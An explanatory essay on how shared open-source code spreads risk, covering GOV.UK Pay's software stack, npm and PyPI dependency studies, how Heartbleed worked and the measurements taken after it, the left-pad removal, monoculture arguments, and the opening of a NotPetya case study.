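# Open-source software as shared infrastructure: why one compromise spreads worldwide, and what AI bug-finding changes

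## The shared code that the world economy runs on

Open-source software is software whose source code (the text programmers write, which a computer turns into a running program) anyone may read, copy, change and use. Banks, hospitals, power companies and governments all run on it, mostly without having chosen each piece. The most important parts here are the shared foundations, meaning the operating systems, libraries and tools on which very many other programs build. Small groups of people, some of them volunteers, maintain much of this code, and everyone else downloads copies. A mistake in the original is therefore usually in the copies too. The wider public first learned this in 2014 from Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL.

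In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Jim Zemlin (2026) calls open source "the essential ingredient" for hospitals, banks, telecoms and transport providers. Zemlin heads the Linux Foundation, an industry body that promotes open source, so he is not a neutral source. But a single card payment shows what he means.

### One payment, from the top down

The Government Digital Service (GDS) runs GOV.UK Pay, the British government's card-payment service. By 29 June 2026 it had handled 139.9 million transactions worth £9.3 billion for 1,728 public services, 243 of them at NHS trusts, according to its *Performance data* (2026) page. GDS's *GOV.UK Pay at 10* (2026) put the total at nearly £10 billion by September.

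Suppose a patient pays a hospital through this payment service. The top layer of software is the application, the code specific to this service. A British government team maintains it in public, and the documentation page *Contribute* lists the components: one collects the card details, another identifies the type of card, a third handles the transaction with the outside payment company, and a fourth stores the record.

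That team used frameworks, which are ready-made skeletons for programs of one kind, instead of writing its own code for receiving a web request and sending back a page. Government as Platform's *Building GOV.UK Pay* (2016) lists the software chosen at launch as Express, which runs on Node.js, for the pages the payer sees; Dropwizard, a Java framework, for the services behind them; and PostgreSQL for the stored data. Express's *Community* page lists eight active members of its technical committee, which meets online every two weeks as needed. One member, Ulises Gascón, who lives in Madrid, says in a sponsorship profile republished by ecosyste.ms that most of his work on Express, Node.js and hundreds of smaller packages is volunteer work with no company behind it.

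Libraries sit below the framework, and each is a package of functions that does one job. Java programs, for example, often use Log4j to record what they do as they run. Apache's *Project Team* page, an older list of Log4j's developers, gives two developers' time zones as Phoenix and Denver.

The card industry's security standard requires encryption. The 2016 post names no encryption library, but Node.js comes with OpenSSL built in. A foundation and a corporation now run OpenSSL as equals, according to its *Management* page. An undated list on its *OMC* page, which may predate that arrangement, names five managers, based in the Czech Republic, Britain, Australia, Sweden and Belgium. According to OpenSSL's statistics for 2025, the two bodies' own staff made about half of the recorded changes that year, and the rest came from individuals and from employees of organizations including Oracle,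 Siemens, Ghent University and Huawei. Fewer people check changes made by others, and five reviewers did two-thirds of those reviews.

Ericson (2025), in *State of the OpenSSL Community 3.6*, counted 1,288 people who had ever contributed code to OpenSSL and 19 with the right to accept it. He also found that 2,150 of the 7,898 packages in Homebrew, a popular software installer for Macs, depend on OpenSSL. The index he used had no location for 78 per cent of the contributors.

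The bottom layer is the operating system, which is usually Linux for a service of this design. *Open Source Development Around the World* (2018) reports that more than 15,000 developers from at least 1,500 companies and 71 countries had contributed to Linux's core. *The Geography of Open Source Software* (2021) found that North America and Western Europe still led in open-source developers overall, but that Asia, Eastern Europe and Latin America were catching up.

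The payment then goes to a processor. Hospitals use Worldpay. Councils and police forces will use Adyen, which GDS's *Building for the future* (2026) announced as the replacement for Stripe. Adyen has built one of its own databases on PostgreSQL, the free database that GOV.UK Pay adopted in 2016. GOV.UK Pay and Adyen are linked only by a contract, but both may depend on the same group of PostgreSQL developers, with whom neither needs a contract.

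Hospital bookings and payments use quite different applications, but the software underneath is rather similar. The supplier CGI built the NHS referral and booking service on what its *Modern e-Referral Service NHS* calls "a lightweight, open-source stack". The Register (2013) reported that the planned rebuild of the NHS Spine, which connects the health service's systems, would use Python frameworks for the application, open-source tools for passing messages and web traffic, and Linux as the operating system.

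### How code gets from its authors to everyone else

A dependency is a piece of software that another program needs. Express is a direct dependency of GOV.UK Pay because the payment team named it as something the service needs. The other packages that Express needs are installed with it and are indirect dependencies. The people who work on a payment service may never have heard of them.

Developers' tools download packages automatically from public services called package registries, such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and Maven Central for Java. A developer lists a package and its acceptable versions, and the tool fetches it along with everything it needs. Many projects accept any newer compatible version, so a release that appears on Monday can be inside a company's product on Tuesday without anyone at the company deciding to include it. Other projects fix exact versions and change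 them only by hand, which strongly affects who is harmed when a release is compromised.

A maintainer decides what goes into a project and publishes its releases. Publishing requires a credential, such as a password, a token or an automated permission, and anyone who holds it can release a new version under the project's name. Upstream is the project where code originates, and downstream is everyone who builds on that code or ships it. A package's reach is the number of other packages or systems that depend on it, directly or indirectly.

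A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do something it should not, such as reveal the contents of its memory or run the attacker's commands. An exploit is a working method or program for using a vulnerability. If the attacker gains control, that is a compromise. Known vulnerabilities get a number in an international public catalogue, where each entry is called a CVE (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The newsletter Resilient Cyber counted over 48,000 new entries in 2025. The catalogue's size depends partly on who assigns the numbers. The Linux kernel's developers began assigning their own in early 2024, and kernel entries rose from 290 in 2023 to more than 3,500 in 2024, although the code had not suddenly become worse. Numbering can also stop temporarily, as it did when the volunteers who do it for the OpenJS Foundation, home of Node.js and Express, took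 a planned break from 17 September to 6 October 2026.

By custom, a person who finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the maintainers and publishes details only after a fix or a deadline. This practice is called coordinated disclosure, and the secret period is the embargo. According to SPI's *OpenSSL Activities*, OpenSSL's maintainers respond to the report, analyse it, write the fix, coordinate with third parties where necessary, and publish an advisory along with the repaired version. Each user then has to install the repair, and attackers can read the advisory too.

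### A flaw in every copy, or poison in the next one

Shared code goes wrong in two ways, and people often run them together under the label "supply-chain attack".

One is the accidental flaw, a programmer's mistake that goes unnoticed and ships with ordinary releases for months or years. By the time anyone finds it, every user of the affected versions already has it, without an attacker having delivered anything. An attacker still has to find running copies, one at a time or by scanning the internet, and use an exploit against them. Some copies will be out of reach or will never run the faulty part.

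The other is the malicious release, a version into which an attacker has deliberately put harmful code. The attacker steals a publishing credential, wins a maintainer's trust, or publishes a new package with a name close to a famous one. The harmful code reaches only people who download that release, so its spread depends on how many people update in the hours or days before someone notices.

Updating promptly fixes accidental flaws but can also install a malicious release. A firm that waits a week before taking any new version avoids many malicious releases but gives attackers an extra week to exploit every known flaw.

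*Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026), from the software-auditing company Black Duck, points out that most malicious packages never get a CVE, so a firm that watches only the CVE catalogue will miss them. The security company Sonatype found 454,648 new malicious packages in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*, but that total doesn't show how many users are at risk. Of the malicious packages that Black Duck identified, 66 per cent were fakes made for the purpose, which typically have no existing users to infect. Attackers had hijacked the other 34 per cent from legitimate projects that already had users.

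### Putting numbers on the dependence

*The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School, estimates what open-source code is worth. According to The Decoder's *Open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation*, the paper combines a census of open-source code inside companies' products with a survey of the code that visitors encounter on companies' websites. It estimates that rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion, the supply-side value. If every company that uses a package had to write its own, the cost would be $8.8 trillion, the demand-side value. Global software spending in 2020 was about $3.4 trillion, so firms would then be spending roughly three and a half times as much as they do.

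The two figures differ by a factor of about 2,100, which measures reuse. Very roughly, each dollar of programming effort is used by a couple of thousand companies, and a mistake in that code is multiplied in the same way. Authorship is also concentrated, with 5 per cent of the developers creating 96 per cent of the demand-side value, according to the abstract that Willison (2024) quotes.

The $8.8 trillion figure deserves less weight than it usually gets, because without open source, companies would buy an operating system or develop one together rather than each write their own. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, thought the paper "fundamentally flawed", though helpful in parts, and noted that the Linux Foundation had sponsored it. Neither figure estimates the damage a failure would cause.

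Between November 2024 and October 2025, Black Duck audited 947 commercial codebases, each consisting of all the code a customer submitted, and found open-source components in 98 per cent of them. The average application had 1,180 such components. In a typical codebase, 64 per cent of the components were indirect dependencies, which the developers never explicitly chose.

The same audit found a mean of 581 known vulnerabilities per codebase, more than double the year before, but that figure includes repeats. If one flawed version of jQuery, an old and very common web library, turns up in ten places in a codebase, the audit counts ten vulnerabilities. Counting each distinct flaw once lowers the mean to 237. A few extreme cases also raise the mean (the worst codebase had 38,998), and the median was 78. Even the median is only a rough guide to danger, because a program may never use the faulty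 part of a component. The sample was not random either, since the codebases came from mergers, regulatory compliance work and internal risk reviews, and Black Duck has a commercial interest because it sells products that address these flaws. Still, sampling bias is very unlikely to make a rare practice appear in 98 per cent of codebases, and the flaws are also common in sectors where they are especially worrying. At least one high- or critical-risk vulnerability appeared in 92 per cent of codebases in financial services, 89 per cent in energy and 88 per cent in healthcare.

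Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) gives the largest figure in circulation, 9.8 trillion downloads in 2025 from four big registries, about 8 trillion of them from npm. Most of these are machines fetching the same packages again, because automated build systems often start from nothing and download every dependency each time. In a recent snapshot of Maven Central, the three largest cloud providers accounted for more than 86 per cent of downloads. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many people use open source, but a decent measure of how constantly the delivery system runs, which a malicious release relies on to spread.

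### What it would mean for harm to stay in one region

Systemic risk is the risk that one failure harms many organisations at once, or spreads from one to the next, so that their losses are correlated. Shared code could create this risk even among firms that have no dealings with each other. *What Is Under the Hood?* (2026), a study of open-source construction software, examines whether construction projects that are loosely coupled as organisations are tightly coupled by the upstream software they share. Open-source packages have many of the links that could create such coupling. *Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* (Ogenrwot et al., 2025) maps 1.3 million packages and versions joined by 20.9 million dependency links, and identifies central libraries as potential points of systemic fragility.

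Harm is regionally contained when the losses fall within a limited area and people outside it can still help. When a river floods and the hospitals in the valley close, patients go to hospitals on higher ground, repair crews drive in from the next county, and the insurer pays claims out of premiums from customers who weren't flooded. A local power failure works in much the same way, and doesn't spread beyond that part of the grid.

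Regional boundaries are hard to find in a dependency network. A bank in Ohio and a bank in Osaka may download the same version of the same library from the same registry within the same minute, and if that version is faulty, both need the same few specialists on the same day. A boundary may hold for code used in only one region, such as a tax program that only one country's businesses install.

But a shared flaw doesn't necessarily harm everyone who has it. The bank in Osaka may have repaired its copy before an attack, kept it off the internet, or been of no interest to attackers. A flaw can expose organizations worldwide while attackers break into only some of them and a handful of firms suffer the serious losses. Whether and how harm from one flaw or one malicious release crosses borders therefore has to be determined from actual incidents. The answer also bears on two newer problems: what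 happens when AI systems find such flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, and how much any one government can do about code that every country uses.

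## 2014 to 2019: Heartbleed and the first measurements of how far one flaw reaches

Heartbleed was an accidental flaw in OpenSSL. The project's developers added the faulty code on 31 December 2011 and released it in version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012. Every later release in that series contained the flaw until the developers released a fix on 7 April 2014. Researchers began counting exposed machines two days after the flaw was disclosed and continued for two months.

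### How the heartbeat leaked memory

A browser and a bank's website encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS, which OpenSSL implements. TLS has an optional heartbeat feature that lets either side check that the other is still there. *The Matter of Heartbleed* by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, the main study of the flaw, describes how the heartbeat works. The sender transmits a one-byte message type, a two-byte payload length, the payload itself (any data the sender likes) and at least 16 bytes of random padding. The receiver sends the same payload back.

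Suppose the payload is the word "hello". An honest sender gives its length as 5 and gets "hello" back. An attacker sends the same word but gives its length as 65,535, the largest number that fits in two bytes. OpenSSL didn't check the claimed length against the size of the message it received. It copied 65,535 bytes starting from the "h", so the reply contained "hello" followed by about 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to it in the server's memory. That memory might include another customer's password or the private key the server uses to prove its identity, and the attacker could repeat the request to read more.

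The fix was a single check that discards the message if its claimed length exceeds its real length. Websites hardly needed the heartbeat, since its designers meant it mainly for a variant of TLS that ordinary web connections don't use. But OpenSSL enabled it by default, and administrators could disable it only by rebuilding OpenSSL from source.

### Who knew before the public did

Neel Mehta, a security employee at Google, found the flaw on 21 March 2014, and Google repaired its own servers the same day. Cloudflare, an American company that carries traffic for many other websites, heard privately and had made the repair by 31 March. Google told OpenSSL's core team on 1 April, eleven days after Mehta's discovery. The Finnish security firm Codenomicon found the flaw independently on 2 April and told Finland's National Cyber Security Centre the next day. The Centre is the only government body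 in the timeline that Durumeric and colleagues published. The American network company Akamai heard by 4 April, and Facebook also knew early.

Once two groups knew about the flaw, OpenSSL's team decided to release the fix. Five makers of operating systems found out less than 24 hours before the release: Red Hat in the United States, SuSE in Germany, ALT Linux in Russia, and the international projects Debian and FreeBSD. Ubuntu, Gentoo, Cisco, Juniper and Google's own browser project, Chromium, found out at the same time as everyone else.

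Early warning therefore depended more on business and personal contacts than on location. A German shop whose traffic went through Cloudflare was protected a week before disclosure, while an American company running its own Ubuntu server was not. Almost no government of a country whose banks used OpenSSL had a role in the process.

### How many servers were exposed, and how quickly they were repaired

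To find vulnerable servers without taking data from their memory, Durumeric and colleagues sent a malformed heartbeat message with no payload, no padding and a claimed length of zero. Vulnerable servers replied with random padding, while others ignored the message. From 9 April, the researchers ran this test on the million most popular websites and on repeated 1 per cent samples of all public internet addresses. A scanner error caused them to miss between 6.5 and 10.5 per cent of vulnerable servers, so a single scan somewhat undercounts them.

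By then many large sites had already patched the flaw, so the researchers had to estimate how many had been vulnerable at the start. For a lower bound, they used a survey of popular encrypted sites from before the disclosure. In it, 32.6 per cent of sites supported newer versions of TLS that had arrived in OpenSSL together with the heartbeat, and 72.7 per cent of those ran web-server software known to be affected, which gives 23.7 per cent of the total. For an upper bound, they took the 60 per cent of encrypted sites that still offered the heartbeat on 9 April. Of those, 91 per cent ran affected software, which gives about 55 per cent. The commonly quoted "24 to 55 per cent of popular encrypted sites" comes from these two bounds. The "two-thirds of the web" figure that circulated in 2014 was the combined market share of two web servers, but many sites running them were protected by an older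 version of OpenSSL or by other means.

The most popular sites fixed the flaw very quickly. At least 44 of the top 100 had been vulnerable, but only five still were after 22 hours, and none of the top 500 were after 48 hours. Less popular sites took longer. On 9 April, 11.5 per cent of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. That share fell quickly for about two weeks, then almost levelled off, and was 3.1 per cent on 4 June. Among all encrypted web servers on the public internet, the share fell from 6.0 to 1.9 per cent over the same period.

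A full scan on 24 April found 588,686 vulnerable machines. Of these, 56 per cent were embedded devices, whose owners could do little because there was probably no repair available yet. The affected products included printers, firewalls, security cameras, power monitors and a till system for pizza shops.

After installing the new version, a site's owner also had to make a new private key, get a new certificate (the file that ties a key to a website's name) and revoke the old one, because anyone who had copied the old key before the repair could still impersonate the site. Of the sites still vulnerable on 9 April, 73 per cent installed the repair within a month but only 10 per cent replaced their certificates, and 14 per cent of those kept the same private key, which made the replacement useless. These figures leave out the most careful sites, which had done everything in the first two days.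 But *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014), which followed certificates over six months, also found that three weeks after disclosure, owners had not replaced over 73 per cent of vulnerable certificates and had not revoked over 87 per cent. Revocations dropped sharply at weekends, even just after the announcement.

Durumeric and colleagues found that leading sites in North America and Europe were at first more often vulnerable to Heartbleed than those in Asia and Oceania, presumably because more of them used OpenSSL. Sites in every region then patched at the same rate. The hosting company made a bigger difference. On 9 April, ten networks held 57 per cent of the vulnerable servers but only 8.6 per cent of all encrypted web servers, and two hosting firms, Minotavar Computers and ZeXoTeK, accounted for nearly a third of the vulnerable ones.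 When a few such companies patched their servers on 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share of the whole internet fell from 4.6 to 2.6 per cent in one day.

Three weeks after disclosure, the researchers also tested whether notifying networks that still had vulnerable machines would prompt repairs. They emailed the contacts for a random half of these networks on 28 April and the other half on 7 May. After eight days, 39.5 per cent of the first group had begun repairs, against 26.8 per cent of the group not yet emailed. The emails were in English, but contacts who replied in other languages did no worse than those who replied in English.

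There is much less evidence of actual harm than of exposure. Traffic recorded at three Californian research networks and a decoy server on Amazon's cloud contained no attempts to use the flaw before it was disclosed on 7 April. The first attempt came from a machine at the University of Latvia 21 and a half hours after disclosure, and by the end of the month the researchers had counted 5,948. Two-thirds of these came from a public service that let people test whether a site was safe. Excluding the decoy, seven attackers succeeded against twelve machines. Four networks are a tiny part of the internet, and a careful spy who picked a few targets would not show up in these recordings, so they are good evidence against mass scanning before disclosure but weak evidence about anything else. The study gives a sum for only one theft, in which twelve customers of an exchange lost 28 bitcoins, then worth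 about $6,500, and the exchange paid them back. Cleaning up cost much more. Cloudflare estimated that distributing the list of its customers' revoked certificates would take about $400,000 of bandwidth a month.

### The monoculture argument

Eleven years before Heartbleed, seven security specialists gave a general reason to expect this kind of event. In agriculture, a monoculture is a region planted with one variety of one crop, so a single blight can destroy all of it. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied the idea to Microsoft Windows, which then ran on well over 90 per cent of personal computers. They pointed to Nimda and Slammer, two worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) that spread so fast because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers". In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer thought that the computer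 scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use the word this way, in 1997.

A trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft during its American antitrust case published *CyberInsecurity*, and the report called for breaking Microsoft's dominance. Dan Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake after it came out, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). But the report's central argument, that redundancy and diversity protect against different things, doesn't depend on Microsoft.

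Suppose a hospital keeps a spare server in case the main one fails, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, as with worn-out disks, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1 per cent of 1 per cent, or one in 10,000. If the cause is a flaw in software that both servers run, they fail together, so the chance is 1 per cent and the spare gives no protection. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Adding more identical servers doesn't help, because the hospital needs one that runs different software.

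Geer wrote *Heartbleed as Metaphor* for Lawfare while the flaw was still in the headlines. He called it a common-mode failure, but wrote that OpenSSL's deployment "was not wide enough to be called an Internet-scale monoculture". The measurements support him. Roughly half to three-quarters of popular encrypted sites escaped because they did not all run the same software. The web server made by Microsoft, the target of the 2003 report, did not use OpenSSL and was safe. Programs built on other encryption libraries, such as GnuTLS and Mozilla's NSS, were safe too, as was anyone still running an OpenSSL release from before 2012, including administrators who had neglected to upgrade.

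The 2003 worms spread from one victim to the next, but an attacker using Heartbleed had to go to each server separately. Some remedies for worms wouldn't have worked against it. In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would load its code at random places in memory, so that an attack written for one computer would often fail on the next. This was a clever reply to the monoculture argument because it kept a single product but made each running copy slightly different. But an attacker using Heartbleed didn't need to know where anything was, because the server sent back whatever came next in memory.

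### Replace OpenSSL, or repair it

After Heartbleed, some programmers wanted to replace OpenSSL and others to repair it. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) compares the project before and after Heartbleed. In April 2014 OpenSSL had no full-time developers, no policy for handling vulnerabilities and almost 1,500 unanswered reports of problems. Its foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations.

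Some organizations replaced OpenSSL with forks, which are copies of a project's code that other people develop separately. The OpenBSD project, which makes a security-focused operating system, created LibreSSL to clean up the code. Google created BoringSSL for its own products, Android and the Chrome browser. Both teams began by deleting old encryption methods and support for unusual kinds of computer. This left less code that could contain mistakes, but some OpenSSL users cannot switch because they need the deleted features.

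A fork gives less diversity than its separate name suggests, because it starts with the same code. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) found that known vulnerabilities in OpenSSL had been present in released versions for a median of just over four years before they were fixed. Many of the flaws in OpenSSL in the spring of 2014 were therefore still unknown, and each fork inherited those in the code it kept. CVE counts understate how many vulnerabilities the forks had. Between 2010 and 2020, OpenSSL had 153 CVEs, LibreSSL six and BoringSSL one, but the researchers found substantially more vulnerabilities in the forks when they went through the forks' code changes, mailing lists and advisories.

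Diversity can also make each library less safe, because it divides the few people able to review encryption code among more projects. Suppose 100 hospitals all use one encryption library, which has a 1 per cent chance of a disastrous flaw in a given year. The expected number of hospitals hit is one a year. If the hospitals split evenly between two unrelated libraries, each with the same 1 per cent chance, the expected number is still one. Disasters come about twice as often but hit 50 hospitals instead of 100, and all 100 are hit in the same year only once in 10,000 years on average. This may be much better for a health ministry, since the hospitals that are still working can take the others' patients. But if dividing the reviewers raised the chance for each library to 2 per cent, the expected number of hospitals hit would double.

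That is the strongest argument for one well-funded version, and the Linux Foundation acted on it. In response to Heartbleed, it founded the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a code audit. Other donations paid for two more developers. The team met in person for the first time in late 2014 and drafted a security policy, a release plan and a style guide. By the end of 2016, the number of changes per month had tripled, and developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Automated testing of widely used open-source code also expanded after Heartbleed.

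Walden counts 66 reported vulnerabilities in OpenSSL in the roughly sixteen years before Heartbleed and 110 in the five years or so after it. He interprets the increase as a sign of improvement because more people were looking for flaws. This seems right, since most of the flaws were already there. But because vulnerability counts depend on how hard people look, they are nearly useless for comparing how safe two projects are. Walden's evidence that money and staff made the difference is weaker. He fitted trends to the 25 months on each side of February 2015, when the project reformatted all of its code, and he first picked that date by looking at the graphs. The code clearly changed then, but OpenSSL received money, publicity and new volunteers in the same year, so we can't tell from this one project which of them mattered most.

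Most of the world stayed with OpenSSL, which was still the most widely used encryption library in 2021. Google's fork serves very large numbers of people, but Google can pay to maintain it. After Heartbleed, everyone else still relied on the same library. It was better maintained and, one hopes, had fewer flaws, but a serious flaw that got through would still affect its users all at once.

### Left-pad and the definition of reach

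In March 2016, the developer of left-pad removed it from the npm registry. Unlike OpenSSL, left-pad was a small package that few engineers could have named. It added characters to the left of a piece of text until the text reached a given length. The code was trivial to rewrite, but its removal made a large share of npm's packages impossible to install because they depended on it directly or through other packages. No attacker or vulnerability was involved.

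In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) mapped the whole npm registry as a graph, with an arrow from each package to every package it names as a dependency. They defined a package's reach as the number of other packages that depend on it, directly or through other packages. They also counted the packages that each package depends on, directly or indirectly, all of which its users implicitly trust.

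An invented registry of five packages illustrates the two numbers. `pad` formats text and has no dependencies. `log` writes records and depends on `pad`. `web` serves pages and depends on `log`. The applications `pay` and `book` depend on `web`.

| Package | Names as a dependency | Packages it trusts in all | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pad` | nothing | 0 | 4 |
| `log` | `pad` | 1 | 3 |
| `web` | `log` | 2 | 2 |
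| `pay` | `web` | 3 | 0 |
| `book` | `web` | 3 | 0 |

Only one package lists `pad` as a dependency, but all four others depend on it. `pay` lists one dependency but depends on three packages. Both columns of totals add up to 9, so the average package depends on 1.8 others and reaches 1.8 others. The two averages are always equal because each pair of a package and something it depends on counts once in each column. The totals are spread differently across the packages, and an attack or a careless mistake does the most harm in the package with the highest reach.

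A maintainer also has a reach, which is the number of packages that depend on at least one package the maintainer can publish. Someone who maintains both `log` and `web` reaches three packages (`web`, `pay` and `book`). The reaches of `log` and `web` are 3 and 2, but adding them would count the two applications, `pay` and `book`, twice.

### What Zimmermann and colleagues found in npm

Their data ran to April 2018 and covered 676,539 packages, about 4.5 million dependency links, 5.4 million releases and 199,327 maintainers. On average, a package named 2.8 others directly, up from 1.3 in 2011. Because those packages had dependencies of their own, a person installing an average package implicitly trusted 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Express, which GOV.UK Pay uses for its pages, brought in 47 packages, whereas the core of Spring, a popular Java framework, brought in ten. Dependency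 growth slowed around 2016, and the researchers suspect that left-pad had made developers more cautious.

Developers have to trust all these packages because npm has no barriers between them. Even a package that only pads text runs with the same permissions as the program that uses it, so on a server it can read files and open network connections. Packages may also run scripts during installation, before the developer has used any of their code. Only 2.2 per cent of packages have such scripts, according to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), but an attacker needs only one among the 79.

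The five packages with the greatest reach each had between about 135,000 and 166,000 others depending on them. In 2018, 391 maintainers could each affect more than 10,000 packages, up from 59 in 2015. The researchers also estimated how few accounts an attacker would need to reach most of npm. Finding the best possible set is computationally very hard, so they started with the account that had the greatest reach, then repeatedly added the one that reached the most packages not yet covered. Twenty accounts were enough to reach more than half of all packages, and the real minimum could be lower because this method may miss a better combination. Attackers have since stolen maintainers' accounts many times.

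The average of 79 trusted packages covers all of npm, including hundreds of thousands of packages that hardly anyone uses. The 10,000 most popular packages relied on about 20 maintainers each, instead of 39. The paper also gives an average reach of about 230. That should equal the average number of trusted packages, about 80, so the researchers presumably averaged over different sets of packages. More importantly, reach is an upper limit on harm. The graph links names and ignores versions, so it includes packages locked to an older, safe version of a dependency. It also includes programs that never run the faulty code, and it gives an abandoned hobby project the same weight as a bank's payment system.

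Concentration also means that vetting a small number of people can reduce the risk for many packages. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that if npm vetted about 140 maintainers thoroughly enough to regard them as safe, the average number of risky maintainers behind a package would halve. Vetting the code of about 300 packages would have a similar effect, but someone would have to repeat the work with every release. One new release of each of the 400 most popular packages changes more than 100,000 lines of code in total.

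### Newer counts

In 2026, researchers still cite the figure of 79, although it describes npm in 2018. Nobody seems to have repeated the exact measurement, but several recent studies have made similar ones.

*How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) used each registry's own tools to work out which packages were needed by 50 popular projects from each of ten registries. The average was 83.7 packages for npm, 80.3 for Java's Maven Central, 28.8 for Rust and 10.2 for Python's PyPI. npm's average is close to 79 partly by luck, because the study included tools that only a package's own developers install. The order of npm and Maven means little, since there were only 50 projects per registry and the spread was larger than the average. The Java projects named only 5.4 dependencies on average but ended up with another 75, so Java developers see a smaller part of what they depend on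 than JavaScript developers do. This is why it was hard to find which projects were affected by Log4Shell, the flaw in the Java library Log4j that was disclosed in 2021.

Finished software depends on much more than a single package does. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) examined the lists of components that GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, generates for its projects. JavaScript projects had 1,143 dependencies on average, over 1,024 of them indirect. Rust projects had 558, and projects in C and Swift had fewer than 90. The true numbers are probably higher, because when GitHub's tool doesn't know a dependency's version, it leaves out everything that dependency relies on. An application sits at the end of many chains of dependencies, as `pay` does in the small example, so the 1,143 is closer than the 79 to the number of dependencies in the software a company actually runs.

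In *Original Sin of npm*, Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026) traced known vulnerabilities through the dependencies of 1.08 million npm packages, a random sample of about a quarter of the registry. They found that 61 per cent of the packages had at least one dependency. In 21.6 per cent of all the packages, or about 35 per cent of those with dependencies, something in the chain had a known vulnerability. Zimmermann and colleagues had found up to 40 per cent, but the lower figure does not necessarily mean npm has become safer, because they matched flaws to package names, while Robinson and colleagues matched them to exact versions. The sample contained 2.15 million cases of a package with a known vulnerability in its dependencies. All of these cases came from about 1,500 distinct vulnerabilities, and 23 of those accounted for half of the cases.

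Python packages show the same pattern. In *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026) scored the maintenance of 718,750 PyPI packages from February 2026 on a scale from 0 to 10, based on activity in the previous 90 days. They then estimated the effect of each package's score rising to 10 or falling to 0, multiplying the change by the number of packages affected, including the package itself. In the small example, if maintenance of `pad` fell from 10 to 0, the loss would be 10 × 5 = 50, and for `pay` it would be 10 × 1 = 10. On PyPI, 730 packages, one in a thousand, accounted for about 80 per cent of the total.

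Of these 730 packages, 311 (42.6 per cent) had a single maintainer. The researchers counted one maintainer whenever the code belonged to a personal account, so some of the 311 have helpers missing from the figures. Even if the true number were half as large, a good part of the world's Python software would depend on packages that only one person maintains. Only a third of the 730 packages offered a link for donations. Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers, fully supported 277 PyPI packages, but these accounted for only 23 to 39 per cent of the modelled impact. It would be affordable to give all 730 packages the kind of repair that OpenSSL got after Heartbleed, but much of the money currently goes elsewhere.

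### The odds for one installation

How likely is it that at least one of these dependencies is bad? Let p be the chance that any one package is bad, whether through a serious flaw or malicious code. It is sound with a chance of 1 − p. If the packages are independent of each other, all n of them are sound with a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ, and so the chance that at least one is bad is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With n = 79 and p = 0.1 per cent, the risk for the whole set is 1 − 0.999⁷⁹, or about 7.6 per cent. For the 1,143 dependencies of an average JavaScript project, the risk is 68 per cent. The value of p is invented for the example. Nobody knows the real value, and it surely differs between a package with ten active maintainers and one whose author has left.

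The assumption of independence is the more serious problem, because it makes trouble look too frequent and too mild. Packages with the same maintainer depend on that person's habits, laptop and password. Suppose that the 79 packages belong to 39 maintainers with one account each, that an attacker has a 0.1 per cent chance of taking over any given account, and that every package under a stolen account turns bad. The chance of at least one bad package is then 1 − 0.999³⁹, or about 3.8 per cent, half the figure for independent packages. But the expected number of bad packages is still 0.079, so when something does go wrong, about two packages turn bad on average instead of one. If a single maintainer had all 79, the chance of any bad package would be only 0.1 per cent, but all 79 would turn bad together.

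The formula also describes only one installation, and the assumption of independence is even less accurate between installations. Suppose the banks in Ohio and Osaka both install the same versions of the same 79 packages. If their risks were independent, the chance that both had a bad package would be 7.6 per cent of 7.6 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent. But whenever one bank has a bad package the other has it too, so the chance is 7.6 per cent, and it would be the same for a thousand banks with those packages.

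## 2017 to 2024: Attacks and failures that began in one place and cost firms worldwide

The best measurements of software harm crossing borders come from the NotPetya attack of 2017, the SolarWinds break-in of 2020 and the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. These events mostly involved proprietary software, which one company owns and controls. Software companies keep customer records, which nobody has for an npm package, and firms listed on a stock exchange have to report large losses, so researchers could estimate who received the bad code and what it cost them.

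Harm can spread through open-source software in the same way. In all three events, customers installed an update because they trusted its source, and many of them ran the same product. The sums of money involved don't apply to open source, and the response is different too. An open-source library is often buried inside other products, so its users are harder to find and warn, and no single company can recall a bad version from all of them. But anyone can inspect and repair open-source code, while customers of a proprietary supplier have to wait for that supplier to do it.

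### NotPetya and the Ukrainian tax program

M.E.Doc is an accounting program that Ukrainian firms use to report their taxes. *The MeDoc Connection*, an investigation by Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, reports that in June 2017 attackers used stolen credentials to make M.E.Doc's update server pass customers' connections on to a server of their own. Customers could download a tainted update from 22 June. The harmful code stayed dormant until 27 June and then began to spread, according to *The NotPetya Malware Attack on AP Moller-Maersk 2017* (2025) by CyOTE, an American programme on the security of industrial systems.

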